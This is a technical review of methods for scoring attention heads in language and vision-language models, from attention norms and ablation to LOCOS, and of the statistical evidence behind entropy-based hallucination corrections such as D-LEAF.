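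$$s_{\text{norm}} = a_j\,\lVert W_O v_j \rVert$$

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) proposed scoring a head by the length of its attention-weighted value vectors. This takes one extra matrix multiplication and doesn't require knowing the right answer. But a long vector may have no effect on the output word being examined, because the effect also depends on the vector's direction, which length doesn't measure.

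Projection takes direction into account. If $u_y$ is the row of the final matrix that produces the logit of word $y$, then

$$\phi_j = u_y^{\top}\,(a_j W_O v_j)$$

is the amount that token $j$ adds to that logit through this head, leaving out a rescaling step. One run is again enough for all heads, but someone has to choose $y$. For an error, the natural choice is the wrong word, or the difference between the wrong word's vector and the right word's. Like the logit terms of Ferrando and colleagues, the projection leaves out indirect effects, so an early head may score close to zero even if a later feed-forward block turns its output into the answer.

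A gradient-based score covers indirect effects too. Imagine a dial $\xi_h$ that multiplies the output of head $h$ and normally stands at 1. The score is the size of the derivative of the loss with respect to the dial:

$$s_{\text{grad}} = \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \xi_h}\right|, \qquad L = -\log p(\text{right word})$$

One forward and one backward pass give the derivative for every head. However, the derivative describes the effect of a very small change in a head's scale, so it may not predict the effect of switching the head off, which is a large change.

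Ablation measures the large change directly, as the rise in loss when someone removes the head:

$$s_{\text{abl}} = L(\text{without } h) - L$$

Ablating each head separately takes one extra run per head, or 1,024 per input in a model with 32 layers of 32 heads. The result also depends on what replaces the head's output. Zeros can give later layers an input unlike any they received in training, so many researchers substitute the head's average output. If other heads compensate for the loss, ablation will understate the head's usual role.

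An example shows how far the scores can disagree. Suppose a model can draw on five tokens, one of which holds the right answer, "Lima", and the only serious rival is "Oslo". Three heads in the last layer attend to the "Lima" token:

- Head A gives it a weight of 0.9, but the vector $W_O v$ there has length 0.1.
- Head B gives it 0.2, and the vector has length 10.
- Head C gives it 0.5, and the vector has length 10 but is at right angles to the directions for both words.

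The vectors of A and B point exactly along $u_{\text{Lima}}$, which has length 1. Each head divides its remaining weight evenly over the other four tokens, whose contributions through the head don't affect either word. "Oslo" would lead by 1 logit without the three heads, but with them "Lima" leads by 0.09 + 2 − 1 = 1.09, which gives it a probability of 75%.

| Score | Head A | Head B | Head C |
|---|---|---|---|
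| Mass on "Lima" (also the peak weight) | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Entropy, in nats | 0.46 | 1.61 | 1.39 |
| Weight times vector length | 0.09 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| Projection onto "Lima" | 0.09 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Gradient | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Rise in loss after removal | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0 |

Removing head A leaves "Lima" ahead by 1.00, but removing head B puts "Oslo" ahead by 0.91 and makes the answer wrong. A diagnostic based on attention weights would rank A first and might flag B as faulty, because B's entropy is the highest possible over five tokens. A score based on vector length would pick out C, which has no influence on the choice. The gradient ranks the heads correctly but estimates only about half of B's effect, because the loss rises more steeply as the lead of "Lima" shrinks.

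### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were debating whether attention weights explain a model's outputs before large language models were widely used, and the best-known exchange concerned a simpler kind of network. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) mainly studied BiLSTMs, which read text word by word in both directions, with a single attention layer on top. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, heavily weighted words should also matter by other measures, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

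They compared attention with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word, measuring agreement by Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 0 when two rankings are unrelated and 1 when they match. On IMDB film reviews, attention had an average τ of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with deletion. On newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, the averages were between 0.05 and 0.14. Gradients and deletion mostly agreed better with each other than either did with attention.

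When Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients on IMDB rose to about 0.65. They suspect that a BiLSTM mixes information from the whole text into every position, so attention to the position of "waste" is also attention to other words. Transformers also mix tokens in the residual stream, so this explanation probably applies to them.

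Next they kept the trained network fixed and changed only the attention weights. In one negative film review, randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of just 0.006. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while keeping the prediction almost the same, and the difference was often close to the mathematical maximum. In some cases, such as when the model classed a patient as diabetic, changing the weights did change the output, perhaps because a few words in the medical record are strong indicators of diabetes.

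Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights separately for each text, without checking that any trained model would produce the new weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a prediction can have more than one explanation, so finding a second doesn't refute the first.

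They ran four tests of their own on BiLSTMs:

- **Equal weights.** They froze attention at equal weights for every word. On two news tasks the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) fell by less than 0.01, so attention was barely needed there and altering it proves little. On the diabetes task F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- **Random seeds.** They trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. For patients without diabetes, attention varied a good deal from model to model even though nobody had tried to change it.
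- **Trained imitators.** They trained models to match the original predictions while attending differently. This worked on all four datasets they tried, though in most cases the weights could not diverge as freely as Jain and Wallace's search had suggested.
- **Weights as a guide.** They gave fixed weights to a simple network that sees each word in isolation. On IMDB it reached an F1 of 0.905 with the original attention, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with an imitator's weights. The original weights also beat the imitator's on two of the other three datasets.

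The two teams agree that very different weights can accompany the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter present evidence that trained weights still carry information about which words matter, and they argue that this can support a plausible explanation even if it is not the one faithful account. Plausibility isn't enough for locating a fault, because a plausible explanation may identify the wrong head and lead to a repair in the wrong place.

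Others questioned the use of attention more broadly. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why anyone who wants faithful importance scores for input words should prefer attention to saliency methods, which are designed for that purpose. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested whether attention increased human users' trust in and reliance on the model in tasks where attention does correlate with feature importance. They concluded that attention cannot serve as an explanation even in those tasks.

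Kobayashi and colleagues scored BERT's tokens by attention weight times value-vector length. Special tokens contributed little by this score, because the large weights on [SEP] mostly multiplied small vectors. This fits Clark and colleagues' finding that changing the attention to [SEP] would hardly have changed BERT's output. In a translation model, the same score gave reasonable alignments between source and target words. Leaving out the value vectors may therefore explain part of the mismatch between attention and importance.

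### How many heads matter

These papers mostly asked which words matter to a prediction. Two studies from 2019 asked which heads do, by removing them.

Michel, Levy and Neubig, in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from trained models without retraining. Removing a single head usually made no significant difference, and some layers worked about as well with only one head left. When they pruned many heads at once in order of the gradient score, they could remove about 20% of the heads in a translation model and 40% in BERT with no noticeable loss. Voita, Talbot and colleagues, in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, trained an English–Russian translation model further with a penalty that gradually shut heads off. The model lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a translation score out of 100, with 38 of its 48 encoder heads removed. Many of the remaining heads had recognisable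 roles, such as attending to a neighbouring word, following a grammatical relation or picking out rare words.

A randomly chosen head is thus unlikely to matter much on average, and an odd attention pattern in such a head may be harmless. But both studies measured average performance over a test set. A head that adds nothing on average could still determine a particular caption, so its presence on a pruning list is weak evidence about whether it caused a particular error.

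### Ranking heads by what they write

A direct way to compare head scores is to remove the top-ranked heads under each score and see which removal reduces performance most. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, did this for heads that retrieve facts from long texts. They used NoLiMa, a benchmark that hides one relevant statement, the "needle", in a long text and asks a question whose answer depends on the statement's meaning. For example, a head might have to attend to "Eiffel Tower" and produce an output that makes the name "Yuki" more likely.

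Their score, LOCOS, builds on the projection $\phi_j$. Whenever the model produces a correct answer token, they add up $\phi_j$ over the tokens $N$ of the needle and subtract the amount that an equally long stretch of the remaining text contributes on average:

$$S = \sum_{j \in N} \phi_j \;-\; \frac{|N|}{n-|N|}\sum_{j \notin N}\phi_j$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the text. The final score is the average over all correct answer tokens. In the paper's illustration, a 12-token needle adds 4.7 to the logit of "Yuki", while the other 2,988 tokens add 58.3 in total. Twelve of those other tokens together add 0.23 on average, so the head's score for this step is about 4.47. Without the length correction, the head would seem to depend mostly on irrelevant text.

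The main alternative, a score by Wu and colleagues, credits a head when its highest attention weight falls on a token in the needle and the model then writes that token. This works for copying, and the best head scored 0.97 on a literal retrieval task. On NoLiMa, the best score was 0.03 because the answer is rarely the token that the head attends to.

To test the rankings, Gema and colleagues ablated heads and measured ROUGE-L, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones, on 800 questions they had not used to score the heads. The intact Qwen3-8B, an open language model, scored 0.401. Removing the top 50 heads by LOCOS, about 4% of the total, reduced the score to 0.000. Removing the top 50 by Wu's score, which is calculated on literal retrieval, reduced it to 0.292, and removing random heads never reduced it below 0.358. Removing the top 50 LOCOS heads also reduced the score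 to nearly zero in four of the other five models, and to 0.077 in the fifth, Qwen3-32B.

To test how much of the advantage comes from measuring what heads write, Gema and colleagues replaced $\phi_j$ in the LOCOS formula with plain attention weights. On Qwen3-8B, ablating the top 50 heads ranked by this version left a score of 0.148, which closed about half of the gap between 0.292 and zero without any information about value vectors. The two versions performed similarly on two models, and LOCOS did better on three. On Gemma-3-27B, ablating the heads chosen by the attention-only version did more damage from 20 heads upward (0.118 against 0.369 at 20 heads). Including what heads write seems to make the ranking more reliable across models, but it doesn't always give better results.

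Removing heads that favour the right answer mainly because of text outside the needle had little effect on NoLiMa, which suggests that losing support for the right word was not enough to cause the collapse. Removing the LOCOS heads also left simple arithmetic and recall of well-known facts near normal, so the collapse did not come from general damage to the model.

The effect was less uniform on other long-text tasks. On MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, ablating the LOCOS heads lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 0.55 to 0.08. In the Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 models, however, ablating Wu's heads lowered scores more than ablating the LOCOS heads did.

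In the ablation, Gema and colleagues replaced each head's query with an average one but left its value and output matrices unchanged. The head still produced output, but it could no longer adjust where it attended according to the content. The experiment therefore shows that content-based attention in these heads, as a group, is necessary for the task.

LOCOS doesn't establish the importance of any single head. The team tested heads one at a time with activation patching, which copies a head's activity from a run with the needle into a run without it. Only 2 of the top 10 heads by patching were also in the LOCOS top 10 for Qwen3-8B, and 3 were for Gemma-3-12B. LOCOS also ranked some first-layer heads in Gemma-3-12B near the top, but patching did not. The paper gives two possible explanations, which its results can't distinguish: later layers may cancel what those heads write, or parallel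 heads may compensate when one changes. Patching takes roughly a hundred times as much compute as LOCOS, so the team ran it on only two of the six models.

LOCOS averages over answers the model got right, so it finds heads that support correct answers. If one of these heads fails to read the needle, the model could plausibly answer wrongly, but the study did not examine wrong answers. A version of LOCOS for tracing errors would have to project onto the wrong word.

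### Selecting heads by where they look

In *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that point to the object described by a phrase such as "third from right". In LLaVA-1.5-7B, an image-reading model with 1,024 heads, the attention maps averaged over all heads were sparse and noisy, but a few individual heads had much clearer maps.

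Their selection uses two scores, both taken from the last text token's attention to the image. The first is attention mass. Most heads give the image little weight, so Kang and colleagues set a threshold where the sorted curve bends most sharply, at 0.24 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and discarded the heads below it. The second is spatial entropy, which measures whether attention forms one patch or many. They marked every image token with above-average weight, grouped adjacent marked tokens into clusters $C_1, \dots, C_K$, and computed

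$$H_{\text{spatial}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{|C_i|}{\sum_k |C_k|}$$

Suppose a head divides its attention evenly over 20 image tokens. Its ordinary entropy is 3.00 nats regardless of where those tokens are. Its spatial entropy is 0 if they form one block, 0.69 if they form two equal blocks and 3.00 if they are all isolated. But a single block has a spatial entropy of 0 whether it covers 5 tokens or half the image.

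For each of 1,000 pictures, Kang and colleagues noted the 10 remaining heads with the lowest spatial entropy, then ranked heads by how often they appeared among these 10. They combined the attention maps of the top three heads and drew a box around the result. With LLaVA-1.5-13B, the box matched the labelled object 87.2% of the time on the validation set of RefCOCO, a standard test. The best earlier method without extra training reached 65.0%, and Shikra-13B, a model trained to produce boxes, reached 87.8%.

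Neither score worked alone, with attention mass giving 23.9% and spatial entropy 31.3%. A head can have high attention mass without focusing on any part of the image, and a head with low spatial entropy may give the image almost no attention. Choosing the best heads for each image, instead of using the same three for every image, gave 67.4%.

Kang and colleagues attribute that last difference to consistency, arguing that a head that forms neat clusters across many pictures is following the text. Consistency doesn't guarantee this, since a head that always attends to the centre of the image would also form neat clusters. Their comparison with labelled objects is stronger evidence. Heads that appeared more often also overlapped better with the right object, with a rank correlation above 0.7 in every model.

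The same heads might help explain errors. When LLaVA-1.5-13B failed to find the third banana from the right, one of its selected heads was attending to both the third and the fourth. That head may have failed to distinguish the two, or an earlier layer may have passed it ambiguous information. Kang and colleagues did not test whether removing the heads changes the model's answers, so their results show that the heads carry information about location, but not that the model uses it.

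### Chance findings among 1,024 heads

Searching over heads requires many comparisons. Suppose someone measures the entropy of each of 1,024 heads on right and wrong answers and flags every head with a difference at p < 0.05. Even if no head truly differed, the test would flag about 51 of them (1,024 × 0.05), so a list of 80 flagged heads could be mostly false alarms. Trying seven scores on each head raises the number of tests to 7,168 and the expected number of false alarms to about 358.

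Reporting only the top-ranked heads still leaves the multiple-comparisons problem. Among 1,024 independent heads with no real difference, the most extreme observed difference will typically be more than three standard errors from zero, which would look convincing if that head were the only one tested.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here a head would need p < 0.00005. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%, but it can miss real differences of moderate size. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

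$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{1024} \times 0.05$$

and flags the first $k$ heads. To flag 40 heads, for example, the 40th smallest p-value must be no more than 0.00195. If the tests are independent, false alarms make up at most 5% of the flagged heads on average.

However, heads are not independent, because they read from the same residual stream and, in models such as Qwen3, groups of heads share their keys and values. The expected number of false alarms is still 51, but one study might produce 10 and another 200. To account for this dependence, the researcher can use a permutation test, which shuffles the labels "right" and "wrong" among the answers, recalculates the difference for all heads and records the largest. After 1,000 shuffles, a head counts as different only if its real difference exceeds 95% of those maxima.

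Another safeguard is to choose heads on one set of examples and compare them with random heads on another, as Gema and colleagues did. Heads that scored highest by chance should then do no better than the random ones.

These methods protect only against differences that arise by chance. With enough examples, even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant, and hundreds of heads that only carry forward an earlier layer's error may pass a strict test.

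## Hallucinated objects in models that read images

The most explicit claim that entropy can find a faulty layer concerns image captions. Yang and colleagues built their entropy measure into a correction method called D-LEAF (Dynamic Layer-wise Entropy and Attention Fusion). As the model generates each word, D-LEAF flags layers by entropy, picks heads within them by attention mass on the image, and changes where those heads attend before the next layer runs. The corrected captions name far fewer absent objects. But a correction can reduce hallucinations even if it is applied in the wrong place, and the details of D-LEAF suggest that it makes corrections almost everywhere.

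### How D-LEAF flags and corrects

D-LEAF is a response to SPIN, a method that Sarkar and colleagues published in 2025. Within each layer, SPIN suppresses the heads that attend least to the image. Yang and colleagues object that if a layer as a whole attends strongly to the image, even its weakest heads may be working properly. D-LEAF therefore selects layers before heads.

Their layer measure, Layer Image Attention Entropy (LIAE), takes the largest weight that any head in the layer gives each image token, rescales these maxima to sum to 1 and computes their entropy. Their head measure, Image Attention Focus (IAF), is the total attention weight that a head gives the image tokens.

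D-LEAF flags a layer if its entropy (LIAE) is higher than the lowest LIAE so far in the same run. Suppose five layers have entropies of 4.0, 3.6, 3.9, 3.2 and 3.5. D-LEAF flags layer 3, because 3.9 is above layer 2's 3.6, and layer 5, because 3.5 is above layer 4's 3.2. The rule has no margin, so it treats an excess of 0.0001 the same as an excess of 1.

In a flagged layer, D-LEAF takes the heads with the lowest IAF and mixes in the image weights of the head with the highest:

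$$A_{h,v}^{(l)} \leftarrow \gamma\, A_{\text{best},v}^{(l)} + (1-\gamma)\, A_{h,v}^{(l)}$$

Here $A_{h,v}^{(l)}$ holds the weights that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives to the image tokens, and $\gamma$ sets how much of the best head's pattern the weak head receives. The weights on text tokens stay as they were, and neither the formula nor the printed pseudocode rescales the row afterwards. This may matter. Take a weak head with 0.05 of its attention on the image and a best head with 0.70. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the weak head's image mass rises to 0.635 while its text weights still sum to 0.95, for a total of 1.585. If the code works this way, the correction also makes the head's contribution to the residual stream larger. (If the code mixes the scores before the softmax instead, the row still sums to 1.)

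### Fewer absent objects, and fewer objects

Yang and colleagues tested D-LEAF with CHAIR, a metric that compares the objects named in a caption with the labelled objects in COCO, a standard collection of photographs. CHAIR's sentence-level rate is the share of captions that name at least one absent object, and its instance-level rate is the share of object mentions that are wrong. Their baseline was greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable next word.

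| Model | Greedy, % of captions | SPIN, % | D-LEAF, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 47.08 | 29.04 | 23.44 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 34.00 | 24.56 | 11.56 |
| Shikra | 54.64 | 38.56 | 26.35 |
| InstructBLIP | 48.12 | 48.80 | 22.44 |
| Qwen-VL | 46.88 | 33.72 | 25.24 |

Each figure is a mean over five runs. The drop from SPIN to D-LEAF is 53% on MiniGPT-4, the figure quoted in the paper's abstract, but 19% on LLaVA-1.5. All five models date from 2023, so the results don't show how well the method works on the image-reading models of 2026.

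The LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 figures also depend on a "layer prior", a range of layers that the researchers fix in advance. D-LEAF does not change layers outside this range. Without the prior, the rates are 26.20% and 14.60%. On LLaVA-1.5, D-LEAF is then only 2.8 points ahead of SPIN, and the standard deviation between runs was about 2.5 points for each method.

The gains came with a lower F1, which fell from 77.22 to 74.88 on LLaVA-1.5, from 69.60 to 66.06 on MiniGPT-4 and from 73.92 to 70.06 on InstructBLIP. F1 normally combines precision, the share of named objects that are real, with recall, the share of real objects that the caption names. The drops in F1 look small because precision rose while recall fell. If F1 has its usual definition, the instance-level rates imply that recall fell from about 69% to 63% on LLaVA-1.5 and from about 57% to 51% on MiniGPT-4.

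A model can lower its CHAIR rate by writing less. *ONLY* (2025), which proposes a different correction, tested ordinary decoding at two caption length limits. With at most 64 tokens, 26.2% of LLaVA-1.5's captions named an absent object, and with at most 128 tokens, 55.0% did. Longer captions have more chances for error, but later mentions also seem less reliable, since the instance-level rate, the share of object mentions that are wrong, rose from 9.4% to 16.3%. If half of the mentions come in the first 64 tokens, about 23% of the later ones must be wrong.

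So cutting captions short would more than halve the sentence-level hallucination rate without any diagnosis of the network. D-LEAF also changes what the captions contain, but shortening could account for part of its gain. The extreme case is InstructBLIP, whose sentence-level rate fell from 23.0% to 1.4% when Yang and colleagues corrected 10 heads per flagged layer instead of 5. They report that correcting more heads made this model's responses markedly shorter and its F1 much worse, and they suspect that it avoids hallucinated words by writing less.

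POPE avoids the problem because it uses yes-or-no questions about whether a given object is in the picture. D-LEAF raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 76.98% to 84.94% on the hardest questions, which are about absent objects that would fit the scene. On all three sets of POPE questions, the gain was less than half a point for Qwen-VL and less than one point for InstructBLIP.

### Entropy rises in every layer

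The evidence that LIAE "pinpoints" layers comes from comparing real and hallucinated object words in MiniGPT-4's captions of 500 photographs. Average image entropy was higher at hallucinated words in every layer, and every head attended to the image significantly more at real words than at hallucinated ones (p < 0.001). Because these differences appear in all layers and heads, they give no reason to suspect layer 12, for example, more than layer 25. Shikra's results were less uniform, with higher entropy at real words in some layers.

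Hallucinated words may get less image attention partly because of their position in the caption, which could explain why the gap is so widespread. As a caption grows, the model has more text to attend to, so the image's share of attention will tend to shrink. The figures in *ONLY* suggest that hallucinations are more common late in a caption. Comparing real and hallucinated words at matched positions would test this explanation.

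The statistics are also hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which is for paired samples, but describe their samples as independent. If they averaged the real words and the hallucinated words within each caption and compared the averages, the test would be appropriate. If they pooled unrelated words, they needed the rank-sum test, and even that would treat words from the same caption as independent. Either way, a p-value below 0.001 indicates that a difference exists but gives little information about its size.

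A layer's entropy appears to differ very little between real and hallucinated words. The researchers had to enlarge the axis by a factor of 1,000 to show the differences, and for single heads they appeared only beyond the fifth decimal place. The researchers mention "softmax normalization" of the attention matrices in the appendix, so the cause is probably a second softmax, which flattens almost any pattern. Entropy after a second softmax also falls when a layer simply gives the image more attention. This could help explain why LIAE and the layer's total of maximum image weights have a rank correlation of −0.85 in MiniGPT-4.

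### What the running minimum flags

This evidence compares a layer with itself at different words, whereas D-LEAF's running minimum compares different layers at the same word. If hallucination raised entropy equally in every layer, D-LEAF would flag the same layers as before. For instance, adding 0.5 to each of the five entropies from the earlier example gives 4.5, 4.1, 4.4, 3.7 and 4.0, and D-LEAF still flags layers 3 and 5. For the rule to find faulty layers, hallucination would have to raise entropy more in some layers than in others, and the test on 500 photographs did not establish that.

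The rule also flags a great deal by default. Suppose the LIAE values of 32 layers came in random order, with no relation to any fault. The $k$-th layer would then have a $1/k$ chance of being the lowest so far, so the expected number of layers that set a new minimum is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{32}\frac{1}{k} \approx 4.06$$

D-LEAF would flag the other 28, on average. Real layers aren't in random order, so the model's usual depth profile could determine most of the result, as it would for OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-1B. A simple check would be to compare how often D-LEAF flags each layer at real words and at hallucinated words. If the rates are about the same, the flags carry no information about the error.

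Yang and colleagues also justify choosing layers by arguing that weak heads cluster. They ranked all heads by SPIN's score at hallucinated words, took the 50 lowest and counted how many were in each layer. They describe the distribution as far from uniform, with most layers below the mean. But random placement would also put most layers below the mean. Fifty heads spread over 32 layers average 1.56 per layer, so any layer with none or one is below the mean, and about 17 of the 32 layers would have that few by chance. Even stronger clustering would need to be compared with the pattern at words that were not hallucinated, because some layers may always give the image little attention.

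### How much of the network D-LEAF changes

According to the paper's experimental settings, D-LEAF corrected 3 to 5 heads per layer, with $\gamma$ between 0.7 and 0.9. The follow-up experiments on LLaVA-1.5 seem to have used much heavier correction. The same pair of results, 20.6% of captions and 6.2% of mentions, appears for 25 corrected heads per layer, for $\gamma = 0.98$, and for corrections anywhere in layers 0 to 25. These three entries most likely describe one configuration. Since LLaVA-1.5 has 32 heads per layer, that configuration would replace nearly all the image attention of most heads in every flagged layer. If the LIAE values were in random order, the rule would flag about 22 of those 26 layers, and D-LEAF would correct about 550 of the model's 1,024 heads.

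Another result is hard to explain as a repair of faulty heads. With $\gamma = 0.03$, a weak head keeps 97% of its own image attention. Yet LLaVA-1.5's rate fell from 47.8% to 27.2%, close to the 24.6% it reached with $\gamma = 0.90$. The same setting barely changed MiniGPT-4's rate, which went from 36.0% to 35.2%. Small changes to hundreds of heads may add up in LLaVA-1.5, or the code may do something that the formula leaves out.

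The printed pseudocode adds to the uncertainty. It starts with the reference set to infinity, replaces it only if the current layer's entropy is higher, and otherwise corrects the layer. No entropy is higher than infinity, so the reference would never change and D-LEAF would correct every layer in the chosen range. The paper criticises earlier methods for this same uniform treatment. It doesn't link to any code that would resolve the question.

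However, one of the paper's own experiments suggests that the researchers ran something else. They replaced LIAE with LIAF, the sum of the same maxima before rescaling, which measures how much attention a layer gives the image. Under the printed pseudocode, LIAE and LIAF would flag the same layers and give the same captions. They did not:

| How D-LEAF chose the layers | LLaVA-1.5, % of captions | MiniGPT-4, % | Shikra, % |
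|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (LIAE) | 20.6 | 12.6 | 25.2 |
| Amount of image attention (LIAF) | 32.0 | 35.4 | 35.0 |

This comparison is the closest the paper comes to a control, because both rows use the same type of correction and differ only in the choice of layers. On MiniGPT-4, choosing layers by LIAF barely improved on the uncorrected 36.0%, so the choice of layers matters a lot.

Entropy may choose more layers rather than better ones. Image attention in models such as Shikra rises through much of the network, so a rule that flags layers with less image attention than the highest level so far would flag few layers before the peak. On Shikra, F1 was 62.5 with LIAE and 67.3 with LIAF, which is consistent with LIAE leading to heavier intervention. Counting the layers flagged under each measure would help to show whether entropy chooses better layers or just more of them.

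(Readers who consult the paper will find that its formula for mixing the two measures assigns the weights the other way round, so that the best row would be LIAF alone. The formula is probably the mistake. The paper states that LIAF dominates any mixture because of its larger scale, and the mixtures gave nearly the same results as the row that the table above labels LIAF.)

Yang and colleagues also varied the range of layers in which D-LEAF could make corrections. The layers are numbered from 0 to 31.

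| Layers open to correction | LLaVA-1.5, % of captions | MiniGPT-4, % | Shikra, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8 | 36.0 | 54.6 |
| 0–10 | 24.0 | 18.8 | 47.2 |
| 5–25 | 37.0 | 12.6 | 53.2 |
| 0–25 | 20.6 | 21.8 | 25.2 |
| 26–31 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 58.0 |
| 0–31 | 22.2 | 16.6 | 28.2 |

The rates appear to come from single runs on 500 captions, which would give each a standard error of about two points, but many of the differences are far larger. In LLaVA-1.5, allowing correction only in layers 0 to 10 produced most of the gain. In Shikra, neither layers 0 to 10 nor 5 to 25 achieved much, but layers 0 to 25 cut the rate by more than half. In MiniGPT-4, allowing correction in layers 0 to 25 gave worse results than in layers 5 to 25 alone.

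The difference between 37.0% and 20.6% could come from corrections to LLaVA-1.5's first five layers or from extra corrections to the other 21, because changing the range also changes the reference. If one of layers 0 to 4 has very low entropy, D-LEAF will flag nearly every layer after it, and starting at layer 5 removes that low reference. The difference therefore doesn't establish that the model's hallucinations arise in its first five layers.

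Yang and colleagues recommend making corrections in layers 0 to 25 because the leading logits level off around layer 26, which they take as a sign that the model has finished processing the image. However, corrections in layers 26 to 31 lowered LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate by more than ten points, as much as corrections in layers 5 to 25 did.

The missing experiment is a control that, for each word, picks as many layers at random as D-LEAF flags and applies the same correction to the same number of heads. If this reduces hallucinations just as much, the entropy adds nothing to localisation. If it reduces them much less, that would be good evidence that LIAE finds layers where intervention works, but it wouldn't show that the errors began in those layers.

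### Do hallucinated objects get less attention?

D-LEAF's correction assumes that some heads hallucinate because they give the image too little attention. *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also measures the share of attention that each head gives the image. It reports that this share is higher in the middle layers and uses a score based on it, SVAR, to detect hallucinated objects. Its correction adjusts how attention is distributed over the image. In one example, the correction changed a caption of two women "engaged in a conversation" at a dining table to say that the first looks at a book and the second at her phone.

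Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that SVAR may work less well in a model such as Shikra, which gives the image a lot of attention in nearly every layer. They separate two stages of visual processing using image attention and the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to a vector from an intermediate layer to see which words score highest there. Their finding is about where the model reads the image, and a layer can be important for that without being the source of a particular mistake.

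The more recent *Same Attention, Different Truths* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) disputes that hallucinated objects get less attention. It compared real and hallucinated object words in LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B, Shikra-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B. In each model, it found a band of layers where attention to the image is high and steady, such as layers 20 to 27 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 15 to 28 in Qwen2-VL-7B. Within these bands, real and hallucinated objects received similar amounts of attention, with no statistically significant difference in any of the four models. Words that don't name objects received much less.

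This directly conflicts with Yang and colleagues, who found significantly less image attention at hallucinated words in Shikra too. The two results may be easier to reconcile than they look, because Wang and colleagues averaged over a band of layers, and a small difference can be significant in one sample and not in another. Differences in word position could also contribute to the disagreement. But if the difference in attention is so small that a change in method makes it disappear, it is a poor basis for deciding which heads are faulty. The Qwen2-VL result, the closest thing to a replication on a newer model, is negative.

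The content of the attended regions did differ between real and hallucinated objects. Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens to the parts of the image with the most attention. The decoded words matched the object in the caption when it was real, but usually did not when it was hallucinated. The mismatch can therefore be used to detect hallucinations, with attention used only to select which regions to decode.

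Wang and colleagues then masked the regions with the most attention and generated the caption again. Some hallucinations disappeared, and the researchers attribute these to ambiguous visual evidence. For example, when the model generated "handbag", it had attended to folds of clothing, which decoded as "bottle". For "bicycle", it had attended to distant grass, which decoded as "truck" or "motor". Other hallucinations remained after masking. A kitchen caption still included a microwave, although the attended region decoded correctly as "vent". The researchers attribute these errors to the objects one would expect from language and similar scenes.

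The masking test shows whether the wrong word depended on a region of the image, but it doesn't identify a layer. It can also affect other words, as when masking removed both the bicycle and a parked car from one caption. Still, whether the word depended on the region matters for any method that increases attention to the image. In the microwave example, the model already attended to the vent and represented it correctly. Copying that attention pattern to more heads might strengthen the correct evidence, but no head showed the inattention to the image that a low IAF is supposed to reveal.

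*Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) similarly finds that the sharpness or fragmentation of a model's attention to the image has almost no correlation with whether the answer is right. A classifier trained on the attention of all 32 layers did better, with an AUROC of 0.725. (AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) A single hidden state, the vector at one point in the residual stream, gave 0.956. Attention therefore carries some information about errors, but hidden states were far better for detecting them, and anyone with access to attention weights can usually access hidden states too.

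The same study reports that attention is causally necessary for the answers, even though its structure doesn't predict whether they are correct. It traces reliability to a small set of components in late layers, while Jiang and colleagues emphasise the middle layers and D-LEAF's best range on LLaVA-1.5 starts at layer 0. These findings are compatible because the first study located where correctness becomes readable, Jiang and colleagues located where the model gathers visual information, and D-LEAF located where a correction reduces hallucinations. A particular error need not begin in any of these places.

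### Heads that promote a hallucinated word

Ablation can also measure a head's effect on a hallucinated word. One removes the head, keeping the image and the caption so far fixed, and measures how far the log-probability of the wrong word falls. If removing the head lowers the probability of "table" from 0.40 to 0.10, the head's effect is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$.

This number should be compared with the effect for real objects. Suppose removing the same head also lowers the probability of "chair", which is in the picture, from 0.60 to 0.15. The effect is again 1.39, and the head seems to promote furniture in general. If "chair" falls only to 0.55, the effect is 0.09, and the head promotes the hallucinated object much more than the real one. Suppressing the head would then probably improve the caption. The test takes one extra run per head for every word, so it is practical for a study of a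 few hundred captions but not for everyday use.

A different team took this general approach in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Modular Attribution and Intervention* (Tianyun Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025). Their method, AD-HH, identifies hallucination-prone heads in advance and suppresses them as the model writes, so the compute-heavy search happens only once. AD-HH is a better starting point for causal claims than LIAE or IAF because its attribution depends on how the heads affect the output. Even so, a head that promotes "table" may only be passing on a signal from an earlier layer.

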